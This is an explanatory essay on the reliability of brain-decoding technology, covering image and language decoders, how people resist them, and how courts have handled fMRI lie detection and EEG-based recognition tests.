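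The scores are a better guide than the pictures. In the usual tests, which offer only two candidates, Brain-IT was right 96 to 99.5 percent of the time. Beliy and colleagues warn that such high scores misleadingly make the problem look nearly solved. When they compared one participant's reconstructions with all 1,000 test pictures, the right picture came first 39 percent of the time. Chance is 0.1 percent, and earlier systems managed 23 to 26 percent. Brain-IT therefore recovers a lot of information and is a clear improvement, though it still ranked a wrong picture first in most cases.

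Even the 39 percent may partly reflect how the researchers measured it. They compared the pictures using features from CLIP, a model that represents images as lists of numbers, and Brain-IT's training had also used CLIP features. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe an earlier decoder that identified the right one of two pictures about 75 percent of the time when judged by the CLIP features it was built on, but performed close to chance when judged by pixels. Brain-IT also outperforms earlier systems on a pixel comparison, so this problem is unlikely to explain its whole advantage.

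The dataset may help too, because its test pictures often resemble its training pictures. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* found that the pictures fall into about 40 clusters, each describable by a single word such as "giraffe" or "airplane". When the researchers removed a whole cluster from the training data, the earlier methods often failed completely to identify it. They did not test Brain-IT, which has a separate component for the layout of the picture and may do better. Still, reconstructing a giraffe in the right place is less impressive if the system was trained on scans of people looking at other giraffes.

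Brain-IT's last step passes the picture through an image generator again. Beliy and colleagues report that this smooths textures and corrects facial details such as a cat's eyes. The result looks more like a photograph, but this step can't add information about what the person saw.

### Does fluency make a sentence more believable?

People tend to judge a statement truer when it is easy to process. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were either easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, but not the hard-to-read ones. Repeating a statement also makes it seem truer, and many more experiments support that effect. Decoded words that appeared in a police interview, then a report, then a newspaper could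 seem truer for both reasons.

Both effects are too small to make people believe a claim just because it is well written, and a result about colour may not apply to grammar. An experiment by Gao and colleagues, which Kamitani and Shirakawa cite, is more relevant to language models. Reviewers who did not know which scientific abstracts ChatGPT had written mistook about a third of its abstracts for genuine ones. If specialists can't reliably recognise invented text in a familiar format, a juror is unlikely to pick out the invented parts of someone else's thoughts.

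Researchers have also tested whether a connection with the brain makes a claim more persuasive. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (2013), Michael, Newman and colleagues ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and found that a brain image had little or no effect on whether people agreed with an article. These experiments did not support a well-known earlier result from McCabe and Castel's *Seeing is believing* (2008). In that study, students read short articles with faulty scientific reasoning, including one that inferred a link between watching television and mathematical ability, and rated the reasoning higher when the article included a brain image than when it had a bar chart or no picture.

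Written neuroscience seems to persuade people more than brain images do. *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) asked people to rate good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some of which included irrelevant information about the brain. This information made bad explanations more satisfying to ordinary readers and to students taking a neuroscience course, but not to experts. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found a similar effect in 2015, and adding brain images did not increase it.

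The closest evidence about jurors comes from lie detection. In *The influence of fMRI lie detection evidence on juror decision-making* (2011), McCabe, Castel and Rhodes had mock jurors read a summary of a fictional murder trial. More of them voted to convict when an fMRI scan indicated that the defendant was lying than when the same evidence came from a polygraph or a thermal image of the face, or when there was no lie detection evidence. When cross-examination questioned the validity of the fMRI test, however, guilty verdicts fell to the level seen without fMRI evidence. But Schweitzer, Saks and colleagues tested brain scans offered to support a defendant's claim about their mental state, and found that the images had no effect on mock jurors beyond that of the expert testimony.

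These results suggest that courts' concern about misleading juries is reasonable, but that a good challenge can work. The results are only indirect evidence about decoded thoughts, because the mock jurors saw scans and lie-detection results, not transcripts. A brain image means little to a juror until an expert explains it, whereas a transcript seems to need no explanation and reads like a confession if it is in the first person. A transcript may therefore be more persuasive than the images in these experiments, and harder to counter in cross-examination.

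### A precedent in facilitated communication

People have mistaken one person's words for another's before, with serious consequences. In facilitated communication, a facilitator supports the hand or arm of a disabled person who is typing or pointing to letters. The method became popular in the United States in the early 1990s, especially for autistic people who spoke little or not at all. Many began to produce unexpectedly fluent sentences, and their families and teachers had strong reasons to want the messages to be real.

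To find out who was writing, researchers controlled what the facilitator knew. *An experimental assessment of facilitated communication* (Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues, 1993) tested 12 autistic people with nine facilitators. Each autistic person was asked to type the name of a picture. In some trials, the facilitator could not see any picture. In others, the two each saw a picture but could not see the other's, and the pictures were sometimes different.

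If the disabled person was the author, the typed word should have matched the picture that person saw. But participants did not correctly name pictures that the facilitator had not seen. When the two people saw different pictures, the typed answer sometimes named the facilitator's. Such an answer is much stronger evidence than a wrong answer alone, because it shows that the word came from the facilitator. Other controlled studies reached the same conclusion.

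By then, facilitated messages had led to accusations of sexual abuse. In Maine, members of a teenage girl's family were accused in messages typed with her facilitator, Janyce Boynton. Howard Shane, a specialist in communication disorders, tested the pair by showing them different pictures. When the girl saw a key and Boynton saw a cup, the typed answer was "cup". Boynton stopped using the method and later campaigned against it.

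Boynton had believed that the words were the girl's, and most facilitators seem to have been equally sincere. In *Clever hands* (2003), Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow asked people to sense and type another person's answers to simple questions. The other person was working with the experimenters and did not try to answer, so when the participants got most of the easy questions right, they were using their own knowledge. Yet they attributed the answers partly to the other person. Asking a facilitator whether the messages were genuine was therefore not a useful check.

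A language model in a decoder can play a similar role by supplying fluent words that people attribute to someone who may not be able to object. The control that pairs recordings with the wrong sentences closely resembles the test with different pictures.

The comparison with facilitated communication, where controlled tests found essentially no messages from the disabled person, is too harsh on the better decoders, which do recover information from the brain. That could make their errors harder to recognise, because readers would trust a transcript with some correct details more than a wholly invented one. Decoders are also easier to test. Some supporters of facilitated communication argued that formal tests made people anxious and damaged their trust in the facilitator, but this objection doesn't apply to running software on thousands of mismatched recordings.

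Facilitators could also see the picture or hear the question, and they often knew the person's family. A general language model has no such information about a particular suspect unless someone provides it. An investigator could easily put a summary of the case in the prompt, perhaps hoping to improve accuracy. The model would then be like a facilitator who had seen the picture, and a transcript that matched the police theory might only be repeating the summary.

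## What happens when the person does not cooperate?

The participants in the studies described so far were trying to help. Tang and colleagues also tested their fMRI decoder on people who were trying to block it, and tested whether a decoder trained only on other people's data would work on someone new.

### Thinking about something else

To block the decoder, participants silently counted, named animals or told a story of their own while they listened to speech in the scanner (Science Focus, *This machine can read your mind*). *Semantic decoding of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (Tang, LeBel and colleagues, 2022), an early summary of the study, reports that people could consciously resist decoding in this way. Alexander Huth, the study's senior author, told Cottier for *Can AI Read Your Mind?* that when people did mental arithmetic or listed animals, the decoding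 "kind of turned to gobbledygook". Telling a different story would probably interfere more than counting, because it gives the brain other meanings to represent.

In a related test, participants heard several speakers at once and focused on a different one on each repeat. The decoder reconstructed the speech they were focusing on. Resistance probably works for the same reason, since the parts of the scan that the decoder uses mostly reflect what the person is focusing on.

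These volunteers were well placed to resist. *Reporting Summary* (Huth, 2023) states that they were members of the laboratory, and The Columbian reports that Huth was one of them. They presumably understood the decoder and had nothing to fear if they failed. A frightened suspect might not manage to keep counting through hours of questioning, and a decoder designed to work around distraction might do better. The laboratory shares the recordings from the resistance experiment only on request, because someone could use them to find ways to bypass resistance.

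### Borrowing a decoder from another brain

In 2023, the need for many hours of training data from each person looked like a further protection. For each of three participants, Tang and colleagues trained a decoder on data from six other people after aligning the surfaces of their brains. These decoders performed "barely above chance". The researchers took this as a sign that training required the person's cooperation.

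Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, matched brains by their responses. They showed the same silent films, or played the same stories, to a new person and two reference participants. They then trained a linear model to predict activity at each point in a reference brain from activity in the new person's brain. When the new person heard a different story, the model converted their scan into an estimate of the reference participant's scan, and a decoder trained on 10 hours of that participant's data turned the estimate into text.

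The transferred decoders were matched to the person using 70 minutes of scans. The decoded text's similarity to the true story was 9.2 standard deviations above chance when the person had listened to stories during those scans, and 8.3 when they had watched silent films. A decoder trained on 10 hours of the person's own scans reached 15.3. The transferred decoders scored 40 to 46 percent lower on this measure, which is not the share of words recovered, but they needed less than an eighth of the scanning. The near-chance result of 2023 seems largely due to how the researchers matched the brains.

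Their fuller study, *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (2025), also found that silent films were enough to match a decoder to a person. In an example from Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts*, the storyteller says she is a waitress at an ice cream parlor and knows it isn't where she wants to be. A decoder matched with films produced "I was at a job I thought was boring" and added that the narrator had to take orders, which is a reasonable guess about a waitress but not something she said.

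It would be hard to get 16 hours of scans from someone who didn't know what they were for. An hour of scans during Pixar films is much easier to get, and a person who watched them for a medical study would have little reason to suspect that the scans could help someone decode language. Tang and Huth warn about this risk. The person still has to lie in the scanner and watch, and *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia* (Airhart, 2025) reports the researchers' view that resistance still makes the results unusable.

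### Private speech and the silent password

People with speech implants want the device to work, but they may not want it to print what they say to themselves. In the study by Kunz and colleagues, decoders picked up some unprompted inner speech, such as when participants counted shapes. This also happened with the ordinary language model that the team used for attempted speech. With that model, the decoders output an average of 0.45 numbers per counting trial for one participant and 2.0 for another, compared with 0 and 0.09 when the participants silently said unrelated sentences.

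When Kunz and colleagues told one participant to remember a row of arrows as words, the signal in her speech area was stronger than when she remembered it as a picture. Thinking in pictures might therefore give some protection against unintended decoding, though few people could do it all day.

The team tested two safeguards, one of which was for devices that decode attempted speech. They trained the decoder on inner speech as well, but labelled those recordings as silence. The decoder still recognised attempted speech and produced very little output during inner speech. They tested this only on stored recordings.

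One safeguard for devices that decode inner speech is to keep the decoder locked until the user says a keyword in their head. In live tests with one participant, the system was 98.75 percent accurate at detecting whether she had said the keyword (95 percent confidence interval 93.23 to 99.97 percent), which matches one error in 80 trials. This figure combines missed keywords, which are a nuisance, with false alarms, which could expose a private thought.

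Both safeguards protect users from accidents. They would not stop someone who controlled the software or had a copy of the recordings, because that person could run a decoder without the safeguards.

Sankaran and Chiong (2026), in *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, argue that the risk to privacy depends on whether a decoder uses signals tied to an intention to communicate. Attempted speech involves such an intention, whereas the signals that represent meaning, which Tang and colleagues use, are active whether or not the person wants to communicate. The distinction is useful, but the leaked counting shows that recording from the speech area of motor cortex doesn't guarantee that the person meant to communicate, so the decoder also has to learn to distinguish what the person means to communicate from what they don't.

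### Does a resisted decoder fall silent?

UT Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023) calls the decoder's output "unintelligible" for people it had not been trained on and "similarly unusable" when participants resisted. A reader might picture a blank screen or a jumble of letters.

Decoders trained on other people had almost no usable information about what the participants were hearing, yet their published transcripts of the same story about a shared cigarette are about as fluent as those from the participants' own decoders. They also contain details that are not in the story. Where the storyteller describes placating a bad-tempered boyfriend, the second participant's transcript reads "my only hope is that she doesn't say anything about the drugs", and later it mentions telling someone "how the girl died". The first participant's transcript dwells on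 going to prison.

The supplement contains no transcript of a resisted session, so we can only infer that resistance would produce the same kind of text. The inference is fairly strong for this decoder, because a language model writes every candidate and the search always keeps some of them. Huth's word "gobbledygook" may mean only that the text had little to do with the story, not that it was unreadable, since the university also called the other transcripts unintelligible and those are readable.

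Other designs may fail more visibly. SemKey, the EEG decoder tested by Wang and colleagues, produced gibberish when given pure noise, and Kunz and colleagues' implant decoder produced mostly gibberish when people thought freely.

A decoder's confidence score can mislead in just these cases. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Confidence-Ordering Reversal under Contextual Priors in Neural Decoding*, studied a system that matched three seconds of MEG to one of 1,464 audio clips. It scored each clip against the recording, then added a score for how well the clip fitted the context. Its confidence was the gap between the two highest totals. Overall, this measure worked well. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct one had the larger gap 87 percent of the time.

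The pattern changed when Zhang and Liu looked only at cases where decoding from the brain recording alone had picked the wrong clip. If the right clip had started in second or third place, context corrected 42 percent of the errors with the smallest gaps and 84 percent of those with the largest. If it had started between 21st and 50th, the figures were 1.37 percent and 0.55 percent. In that group, a more confident answer was more likely to be wrong. In nearly half of all the errors that remained, the right clip had started below 20th place.

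When a clip is ranked 40th, most of the boost it gets from context goes to closing the gap with the leaders, so it can win only narrowly. Two wrong clips near the top have no such gap to close, so context can push them far apart. Nobody in these recordings was resisting, but resistance should push the right answer down the ranking, to where the confidence score was least trustworthy. It could therefore make a decoder less accurate without lowering its confidence score.

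### How a decoder could abstain

In *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy*, Ienca (2026) calls every decoder "a model-mediated hypothesis about meaning". Some hypotheses have too little support to print, and a decoder could withhold them in several ways.

The simplest safeguard is a threshold on the brain evidence. In the earlier example of the bag, the recording favoured the river 3 to 1, but the prior made the decoder choose the door. If the device printed a sentence only when the brain evidence favoured it by at least 20 to 1, it would print nothing here, because the evidence counts against the door. After four such attempts, the combined evidence would favour the river 81 to 1, which would outweigh the prior and pass the threshold, so the device would print the right sentence. The user would avoid a false sentence but would have to go through three failed attempts first.

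This works only if the evidence score measures brain activity. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026) reports that random noise was matched to the right audio clip 66.3 percent of the time when the recordings varied in length, because the length revealed which clip was correct. A threshold would have accepted much of that noise. The score for noise fell to near chance when the recordings were of equal length and training and testing used separate clips.

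For a decoder that writes its own text, developers could check whether the decoded text fits the scan better than text from the language model alone. This comparison can mislead, because the decoder searches for text that fits the scan and would find some that fits quite well even in noise. A fairer check would run the whole search on many scrambled scans too, and print the real result only if it fits better than 99 percent of the scrambled results. About one in 100 uninformative scans would still pass.

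A decoder could also reject input that looks like noise. That would help when an electrode is loose, but probably not when a person resists. A person who is silently naming animals has orderly language-related brain activity, and a good decoder might correctly write about animals. No rule for rejecting input can determine whether that was the thought an interrogator wanted.

Some experimental decoders already withhold uncertain answers. *Confidence-Aware Neural Decoding of Overt Speech from EEG* (2025) describes a decoder for 12 spoken words and a resting state that combines several networks and gives no answer when their predictions are too uncertain. *Semantic Alignment of EEG and Text* (2026) compares an imagined-speech decoder's accuracy on nearly all trials with its accuracy on the highest-scoring ones, and cautions that a high score is not a calibrated probability that the answer is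 right.

Zhang and Liu report most clearly how many answers are lost when a decoder can return nothing. When their system measured confidence only by the gap between the top two total scores, it returned a shortlist of clips for 56.7 percent of the recordings. Considering the brain and context scores separately raised this to 74.5 percent, which still left about a quarter of the recordings without a shortlist. With either method, about 8 percent of the shortlists did not contain the right clip.

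All three of these systems choose from fixed options. The decoder of Tang and colleagues, which writes unrestricted text, always prints something.

### How long will the need for cooperation protect people?

Edmund Lalor, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the Texas study, told The Columbian that researchers were "very, very far away" from quickly reading people's minds without their knowledge. This still seems right for fMRI. Nobody can be scanned secretly, and an unwilling person could ruin a scan by moving their head. The study's volunteers wore custom-made head cases to limit such movement.

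The need for long training is shrinking faster. Tang, Millanski and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping and decoding semantic representations in aphasia after stroke*, transferred decoders to two people with language impaired by stroke. After an hour of silent films and three hours of stories, the decoders recovered the gist of new ones. Tang and Huth (2026), in *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*, found that transferred encoding models improved with more reference participants and more data from each. Their models predicted brain activity and did not decode text, but the Texas decoder relies on an encoding model, so the gains may carry over.

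By contrast, Jalouzot and colleagues found that decoders trained on several people together were no more accurate than decoders trained on one. But they had hours of data from each person, and other people's data should help most when there is very little from the person being decoded.

Portable scanners would remove another obstacle. Huth expects the method to work with functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which measures blood flow with light, using sensors that can fit into a cap. When his team blurred their fMRI data to the resolution of this technique, decoding still worked, though less accurately.

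The need for cooperation makes accurate coerced decoding impractical today, but it does little to prevent false readings. A badly matched decoder could still produce a fluent transcript from a distracted person's brain activity, and an interrogator could mistake that fluency for accuracy.

Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, told Cottier that she worries less about coercion than about people signing away access to their brain data, as they do with their online activity. They could not resist later, because a person can count or name animals only while the scanner is running, and someone could apply a better decoder to the stored recording years afterwards.

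## What have courts done with brain-based evidence?

Text from a brain decoder does not seem to have reached a courtroom yet, but judges have ruled on other attempts to read minds from brain recordings since 2001. In the best-known American cases, judges kept the results from juries even though the people tested had volunteered, hoping the results would support their side. Indian courts at first allowed such evidence, and prosecutors there used a brain-wave test to help convict a woman of murder in 2008.

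### The American tests for scientific evidence

American law on scientific evidence began with a lie detector case, *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which the defendant wanted an expert to describe the results of a blood pressure test. In *Wilson v Corestaff Servs. L.P*, the New York judge Miller (2010) quotes the theory behind the test, that telling the truth takes no effort while lying takes a conscious effort that affects blood pressure. The court in *Frye* excluded the test because physiologists and psychologists did not yet recognise it. Under the Frye test, which some states still use, evidence from a new scientific method is admissible only if the method is generally accepted in its field.

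Federal courts follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the US Supreme Court decided that Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced Frye. Under Rule 702, a judge must decide whether an expert's methods are reliable, whether the expert applied them reliably to the case, and whether the testimony would help the jury. The Supreme Court suggested four things to consider, now known as the Daubert factors:

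- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate, and whether standards control its use
- whether scientists in the field generally accept it

A method doesn't have to satisfy all four, but the side offering the evidence must show that it more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. A December 2023 amendment put that burden in the rule's text.

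Rule 403 separately lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, or of confusing or misleading the jury, substantially outweighs its probative value (how much it helps to prove something). The word "substantially" favours admission in close cases.

### United States v. Semrau

The most detailed American ruling concerns Lorne Semrau, a psychologist whose companies supplied psychiatrists to nursing homes. Prosecutors accused him of billing the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid for more expensive services than the psychiatrists had recorded, at a cost of about $3 million. Semrau replied that the billing codes were confusing and that he had followed the insurers' advice, so the case depended largely on whether he had meant to cheat. Magistrate Judge Tu Pham of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee held a two-day hearing on Semrau's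 brain scans in May 2010 and gave his findings in the *Amended Report and Recommendation* (2010).

Semrau's lawyer had approached Steven Laken, the head of Cephos, which sold fMRI lie detection tests. Laken tested Semrau for free, though he acknowledged that Cephos could profit if courts admitted its tests. He and the lawyer together wrote the questions about the alleged fraud, including "Did you bill CPT Code 99312 to cheat or defraud Medicare?" Prosecutors did not know about the test, so they could not suggest questions or watch.

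In the scanner, Semrau saw questions on a screen, with instructions on when to lie and when to tell the truth. According to Stanford Law School's *fMRI Lie Detection Fails Its First Hearing on Reliability*, the company Cephos believed that lying requires more activity in three regions of the brain. If those regions were less active when Semrau denied the fraud than when he admitted it as instructed, Cephos would conclude that his denials were true.

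Laken scanned him three times. The second and third scans covered charges about separate billing for tests of involuntary movements. The table compares Laken's findings with the jury's later verdicts.

| Scan | Charges it covered | Laken's finding | Jury's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2009, first | Use of a higher-paying code | Not deceptive | Guilty on three counts, not guilty on the others it decided |
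| 30 December 2009, second | Billing for movement tests | Deceptive | Not guilty |
| 12 January 2010 | Billing for movement tests | Not deceptive | Not guilty |

A verdict does not establish who was lying, so we can't use the table to judge how accurate the scans were. But the second and third scans, which both covered the movement-test charges, contradicted each other, and Laken had to explain why the court should believe the third. He said that Semrau had been tired during the second scan after an early start. For the third, he shortened the questions and tested Semrau in the evening.

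Pham noted that none of the studies Laken cited had retested someone after a "deceptive" result, and asked whether a fourth scan would have found Semrau deceptive again. Retesting makes a pass less informative, just as choosing the best of several reconstructed pictures makes a good match less informative. If the scans were independent, a guilty person with a 10 percent chance of passing any one scan would have a 27 percent chance of passing at least one of three.

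#### What the error rates meant

Laken and his colleagues had published accuracy rates of 86 to 93 percent. According to the appeal court's opinion in *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (Stranch, 2012), Laken gave a range of 86 to 97 percent at the hearing and conceded in cross-examination that accuracy in a 2009 study had dropped to 71 percent.

A single accuracy figure does not separate how often a lie-detection test misses liars from how often it flags honest people. *fMRI and Lie Detection* (Wagner, Bonnie and colleagues, 2016) draws on a 2014 review by Farah and colleagues, which describes an experiment in which an fMRI test caught everyone who had committed a mock crime but also classed 67 percent of those who had not as liars. If 101 people took such a test and only one was lying, it would flag about 68 people, all but one of them innocent.

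Laken dismissed the second scan, citing the high rate of false alarms. He wrote in his report that a "deceptive" result from someone claiming to be truthful was accurate only 6 percent of the time. Peter Imrey, a statistician testifying for the prosecution, called the suggestion that such a person had only a 6 percent chance of lying "mathematically, statistically and scientifically incorrect".

A likelihood ratio shows the error. According to Stranch, the 6 percent was the share of truthful people that one study correctly identified as truthful. If a test flags 94 percent of truthful people and every liar, a "deceptive" result is only 1.06 times as probable from a liar as from a truthful person (1/0.94). Someone who started out thinking there was a 50 percent chance that Semrau was lying should raise that to about 52 percent after seeing the result. The result was therefore very weak evidence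 of lying, as Laken said, but it was not evidence of honesty.

*More on Semrau* (2012), a commentary on the appeal, says the court's discussion of error rates could have been clearer, but welcomes its recognition that one number is not enough.

#### Why Pham excluded the scans

Pham accepted that Laken was qualified and that researchers had tested the method in laboratories and published peer-reviewed work on it. But the evidence failed on the other Daubert factors. Nobody knew the method's error rate outside the laboratory. Laboratory participants were typically told to lie about a recent pretend theft, for a reward of perhaps $50, while Semrau was answering questions about conduct from six to eight years earlier and could go to prison. He was also 63, and the main study's participants were between 18 and 50.

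The field had no settled standards for real cases, and Pham thought Laken had broken his own protocol by scanning again after an unfavourable result. Scientists had not generally accepted the method either. Three researchers who had worked with Laken, two of them advisers to Cephos, had written in 2008 that fMRI was "currently not ready" for real-world lie detection.

Laken said that Semrau had been truthful "overall", but under cross-examination he replied "I don't know" when the prosecutor read out individual questions and asked whether Semrau had answered them truthfully. He agreed that Semrau might have lied on some of them. He also recalled testing a man who came out as deceptive and later admitted lying on one question out of about 20. One case can't show how many lies it takes to change the overall result, and Laken had no figure for this.

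Pham also recommended excluding the scans under Rule 403. An overall verdict on truthfulness would not help jurors decide whether to believe any particular statement. Semrau had also risked nothing by taking the test, since Laken testified that an unfavourable result would never have been released. Finally, Semrau wanted to use the scans only to bolster his credibility on the central question in the case, and earlier courts had treated that use of polygraph results as highly prejudicial.

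#### The appeal

The trial judge adopted Pham's recommendation, and the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit upheld it in September 2012. The appeals judges asked only whether excluding the scans was an abuse of discretion, and they could not consider research published after the hearing. So their decision doesn't mean every judge would have had to exclude the scans.

Stranch's opinion raises a harder problem than the lack of studies. Only Semrau knew whether he was lying, so nobody else could check the scans with certainty, and the same is presumably true of many real accusations. Decoders of spontaneous thought are also hard to check, because only the person being scanned knows what they were thinking.

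In a footnote, the court accepted that fMRI lie detection, or "a technology not yet envisioned", might one day be reliable enough to admit. Pham had gone further on one point, writing that such a test might become admissible even if nobody could measure its real-life error rate, provided it improved in other ways.

### Wilson v. Corestaff

On the second day of the Semrau hearing, Miller, in New York, rejected another of Laken's tests for a different reason. Cynette Wilson claimed that Corestaff, a temporary employment agency, had stopped giving her work because she complained about an offensive photograph faxed to her workstation. Ronald Armstrong was the only witness who would testify that a Corestaff employee had made a retaliatory remark. Laken was ready to testify that fMRI showed "to a very high probability" that Armstrong was being truthful.

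Miller excluded the testimony without a hearing on the science. He reasoned that expert evidence is proper only on matters beyond an ordinary juror's understanding, and that deciding whom to believe is the jury's job. Although this was enough to settle the matter, he added that even a quick look at the scientific literature showed that the method lacked general acceptance.

Miller relied on a 1959 decision by New York's highest court about an expert who wanted to testify that heroin addicts were unreliable witnesses. The judges feared that jurors would lose sight of the issues during a dispute between experts, or would let an expert decide whom to believe. Miller's court is called the Supreme Court, but it is a trial court, so his ruling does not bind other judges. The 1959 decision gives his reasoning more weight within New York.

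Meixner (2012), in *Liar, Liar, Jury's the Trier*, argues that courts should not follow this approach, because research shows that ordinary people are poor at detecting lies from a witness's behaviour. He agrees that the tests were too unreliable to admit at the time, but wants courts to leave the question open. Jurors' difficulty detecting lies is a good reason to let them have help, but only from a test that does better than they do under realistic conditions.

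### Maryland v. Smith

Gary Smith, a former Army Ranger, faced a second murder trial in 2012 over the shooting of his roommate, Michael McQueen. Smith said McQueen had killed himself, but he had given detectives three different accounts of the night. An appeals court had overturned his first conviction because the judge had wrongly excluded testimony about McQueen's state of mind.

*Debate on brain scans as lie detectors highlighted in Maryland murder trial* (Laris, 2012) describes the test that Smith took with the company No Lie MRI. Technicians told him to lie about his military service, for example by denying that he had served in Iraq. They then compared his brain activity during these lies with his activity when he answered questions such as "Did you shoot Mike McQueen?" Frank Haist, who analysed the scans for the company, said that the two looked different but that he could not be certain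 Smith was telling the truth.

A difference between the two conditions could have many causes. Denying a tour in Iraq because a technician asked you to is very different from denying a killing. Wagner and colleagues describe an experiment in which the supposed signs of lying appeared whenever the target item came up, whether or not the person was lying about it, so the activity may have reflected attention. Anthony Wagner had testified for the prosecution in Smith's case, but other researchers ran the experiment.

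Judge Eric Johnson heard three days of testimony, including a dispute over an experiment by Giorgio Ganis. Ganis had asked students to deny recognising their own birth dates and detected the lie every time. When he taught them to make imperceptible finger or toe movements as other dates appeared, accuracy fell to 33 percent. The movements gave those dates a meaning too, so the birth date stood out less.

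Johnson found the subject "absolutely fascinating" but excluded the scans. Maryland followed the Frye standard at the time, and he wrote in his order, which Wagner and colleagues quote, that fMRI lie detection "has not achieved general acceptance in the scientific community". He did not decide whether Smith had been truthful.

Joel Huizenga, whose company was involved in the scanning, later called the scans "completely clean", according to Vice's *Lie Detector Brain Scans Could Be the Future of Murder Trials*. This was a much stronger claim than Haist had made to reporters. A judge refused Smith's later request for a new Frye hearing. PBS's *Could brain scans determine guilt or innocence in court* reports that after another appeal, Smith took an Alford plea, in which a defendant maintains his innocence but accepts that the prosecution has enough evidence to convict.

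Maryland's highest court has since replaced Frye with Daubert, in *Rochkind v. Stevenson* (2020). A Maryland judge would now consider general acceptance as one factor among several, but under Daubert Smith's scans would have met much the same objections as Semrau's.

### Brain fingerprinting and the Harrington case

Other tests try to detect recognition instead of lies. Brain fingerprinting, which Lawrence Farwell developed and sold, relies mainly on the P300, an EEG wave that occurs when a rare, meaningful item appears among unimportant ones. The examiner shows the person details of the crime mixed with similar but irrelevant details, and averages the responses over many repetitions. A larger wave for the crime details suggests that the person recognises them.

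Farwell's company advertised "100% accuracy". In *Brain Fingerprinting*, Rosenfeld (2005) compares this claim with the 1991 experiment by Farwell and Emanuel Donchin, which Farwell cited as his main support. Twenty people took part in a mock espionage operation. The test correctly classified 90 percent of them when they had the relevant knowledge and 85 percent when they did not. The researchers had drilled them until they knew every detail, which police could hardly do with a suspect who denies the crime. Rosenfeld also researches P300 tests and had already published work on using them to detect lies, so he was Farwell's rival as well as an expert.

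Terry Harrington was serving a life sentence in Iowa for the 1977 murder of John Schweer, a retired police captain working as a night watchman. Farwell tested him more than 20 years after the murder, using phrases that described the scene, such as "weeds and grass". In an interview in Macmillan's *Brain Fingerprinting*, Farwell says he could determine "with a 99.99% confidence" that Harrington's brain did not contain the information about the crime.

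Even a correct finding of this kind would be weak evidence of innocence, because a murderer may never have noticed the weeds or may have forgotten them. Rosenfeld reports that a similar test detected only 40 percent of people who had picked up details incidentally. If 60 percent of guilty people and 85 percent of innocent people show no recognition, an innocent person is only about 1.4 times as likely as a guilty one to show none. These figures come from different experiments, neither involving a 20-year-old crime, but they are far from Farwell's 99.99 percent.

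Two Iowa courts then considered the case. The ABA Journal's *Truth To Tell* reports that in 2001 a trial judge ruled the test admissible but denied Harrington a new trial, because the test would not have changed the verdict. The judge was hearing Harrington's challenge to his conviction, so no jury saw the test.

In 2003 the Iowa Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Harrington v. State of Iowa* because prosecutors had withheld eight police reports from the defence. Seven of them covered the investigation of another suspect. Witnesses had seen a man with a gun and a dog near the scene, and police believed he was that suspect. Three prosecution witnesses had also taken back their testimony. The judges said they did not need the brain test to decide the appeal and gave it "no further consideration".

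Later accounts confused the two decisions. ABC News' *Mind-Reading Technology Tests Subject's Guilt* reported that an Iowa judge had allowed the technology into evidence in Harrington's 2003 appeal, "and now he's a free man". The article gives the wrong year for the ruling on the test and implies that the test freed him. Farwell's website said brain fingerprinting had been "Ruled Admissible in Court", although Rosenfeld found another page on the site that said admissibility was not yet established. The claim of admissibility had some basis in the 2001 ruling, but Iowa's highest court never endorsed the method.

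### BEOS and the Sharma case in India

Indian forensic laboratories adopted a more ambitious test, Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature profiling (BEOS), developed by the neuroscientist Champadi Raman Mukundan. The person wears a cap of EEG electrodes and listens to short statements without answering. Some statements are neutral, and others describe the alleged crime in the first person. Software then looks for patterns that supposedly appear when someone remembers doing something rather than just knows about it. The developers call this kind of memory "experiential knowledge".

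In 2008 a court in Pune convicted Aditi Sharma of murdering her former fiancé, Udit Bharati, with arsenic. During her BEOS test, she sat in silence while an examiner played statements such as "I bought arsenic". The investigators concluded that her brain had responded as if she remembered the events described, and the judge cited this conclusion, along with other evidence, in finding her guilty. The Bombay High Court later suspended her life sentence and released her on bail while she appealed. In doing so, it did not overturn the conviction or decide whether BEOS works.

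The investigators had written the incriminating sentences themselves, and the software only classified her responses to them, so an error would present their account as her memory. She might also have reacted because she had heard the accusation repeatedly during questioning or was imagining the scene. To rule out these explanations, researchers would need to test people who had heard and imagined a detailed accusation but had not done what it described.

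BEOS had not undergone the independent replication needed to answer such objections. In 2008 a committee led by the director of India's National Institute of Mental Health and Neurosciences reviewed the brain tests police were using and advised against relying on them as evidence. In *Visions of Deception*, Moriarty (2009) groups BEOS with brain fingerprinting and criticises both.

#### What Selvi forbids and permits

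In *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010), India's Supreme Court held that nobody may be forced to undergo a polygraph, a brain-wave test or narcoanalysis (questioning under the influence of a drug), in a criminal investigation or otherwise. The court reasoned that compulsion would violate the constitutional protection against self-incrimination and the right to personal liberty.

People may still volunteer, with safeguards that include access to a lawyer and consent given before a magistrate. Even then, the results are not admissible by themselves, because the person has no conscious control over the responses. But a court may admit information or material that police later discover with the help of a voluntary test, such as a buried weapon.

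This exception gives some protection against false readings, because the police have to find something that exists outside the recording. It doesn't protect someone whose false result merely convinces investigators that they have the right suspect.

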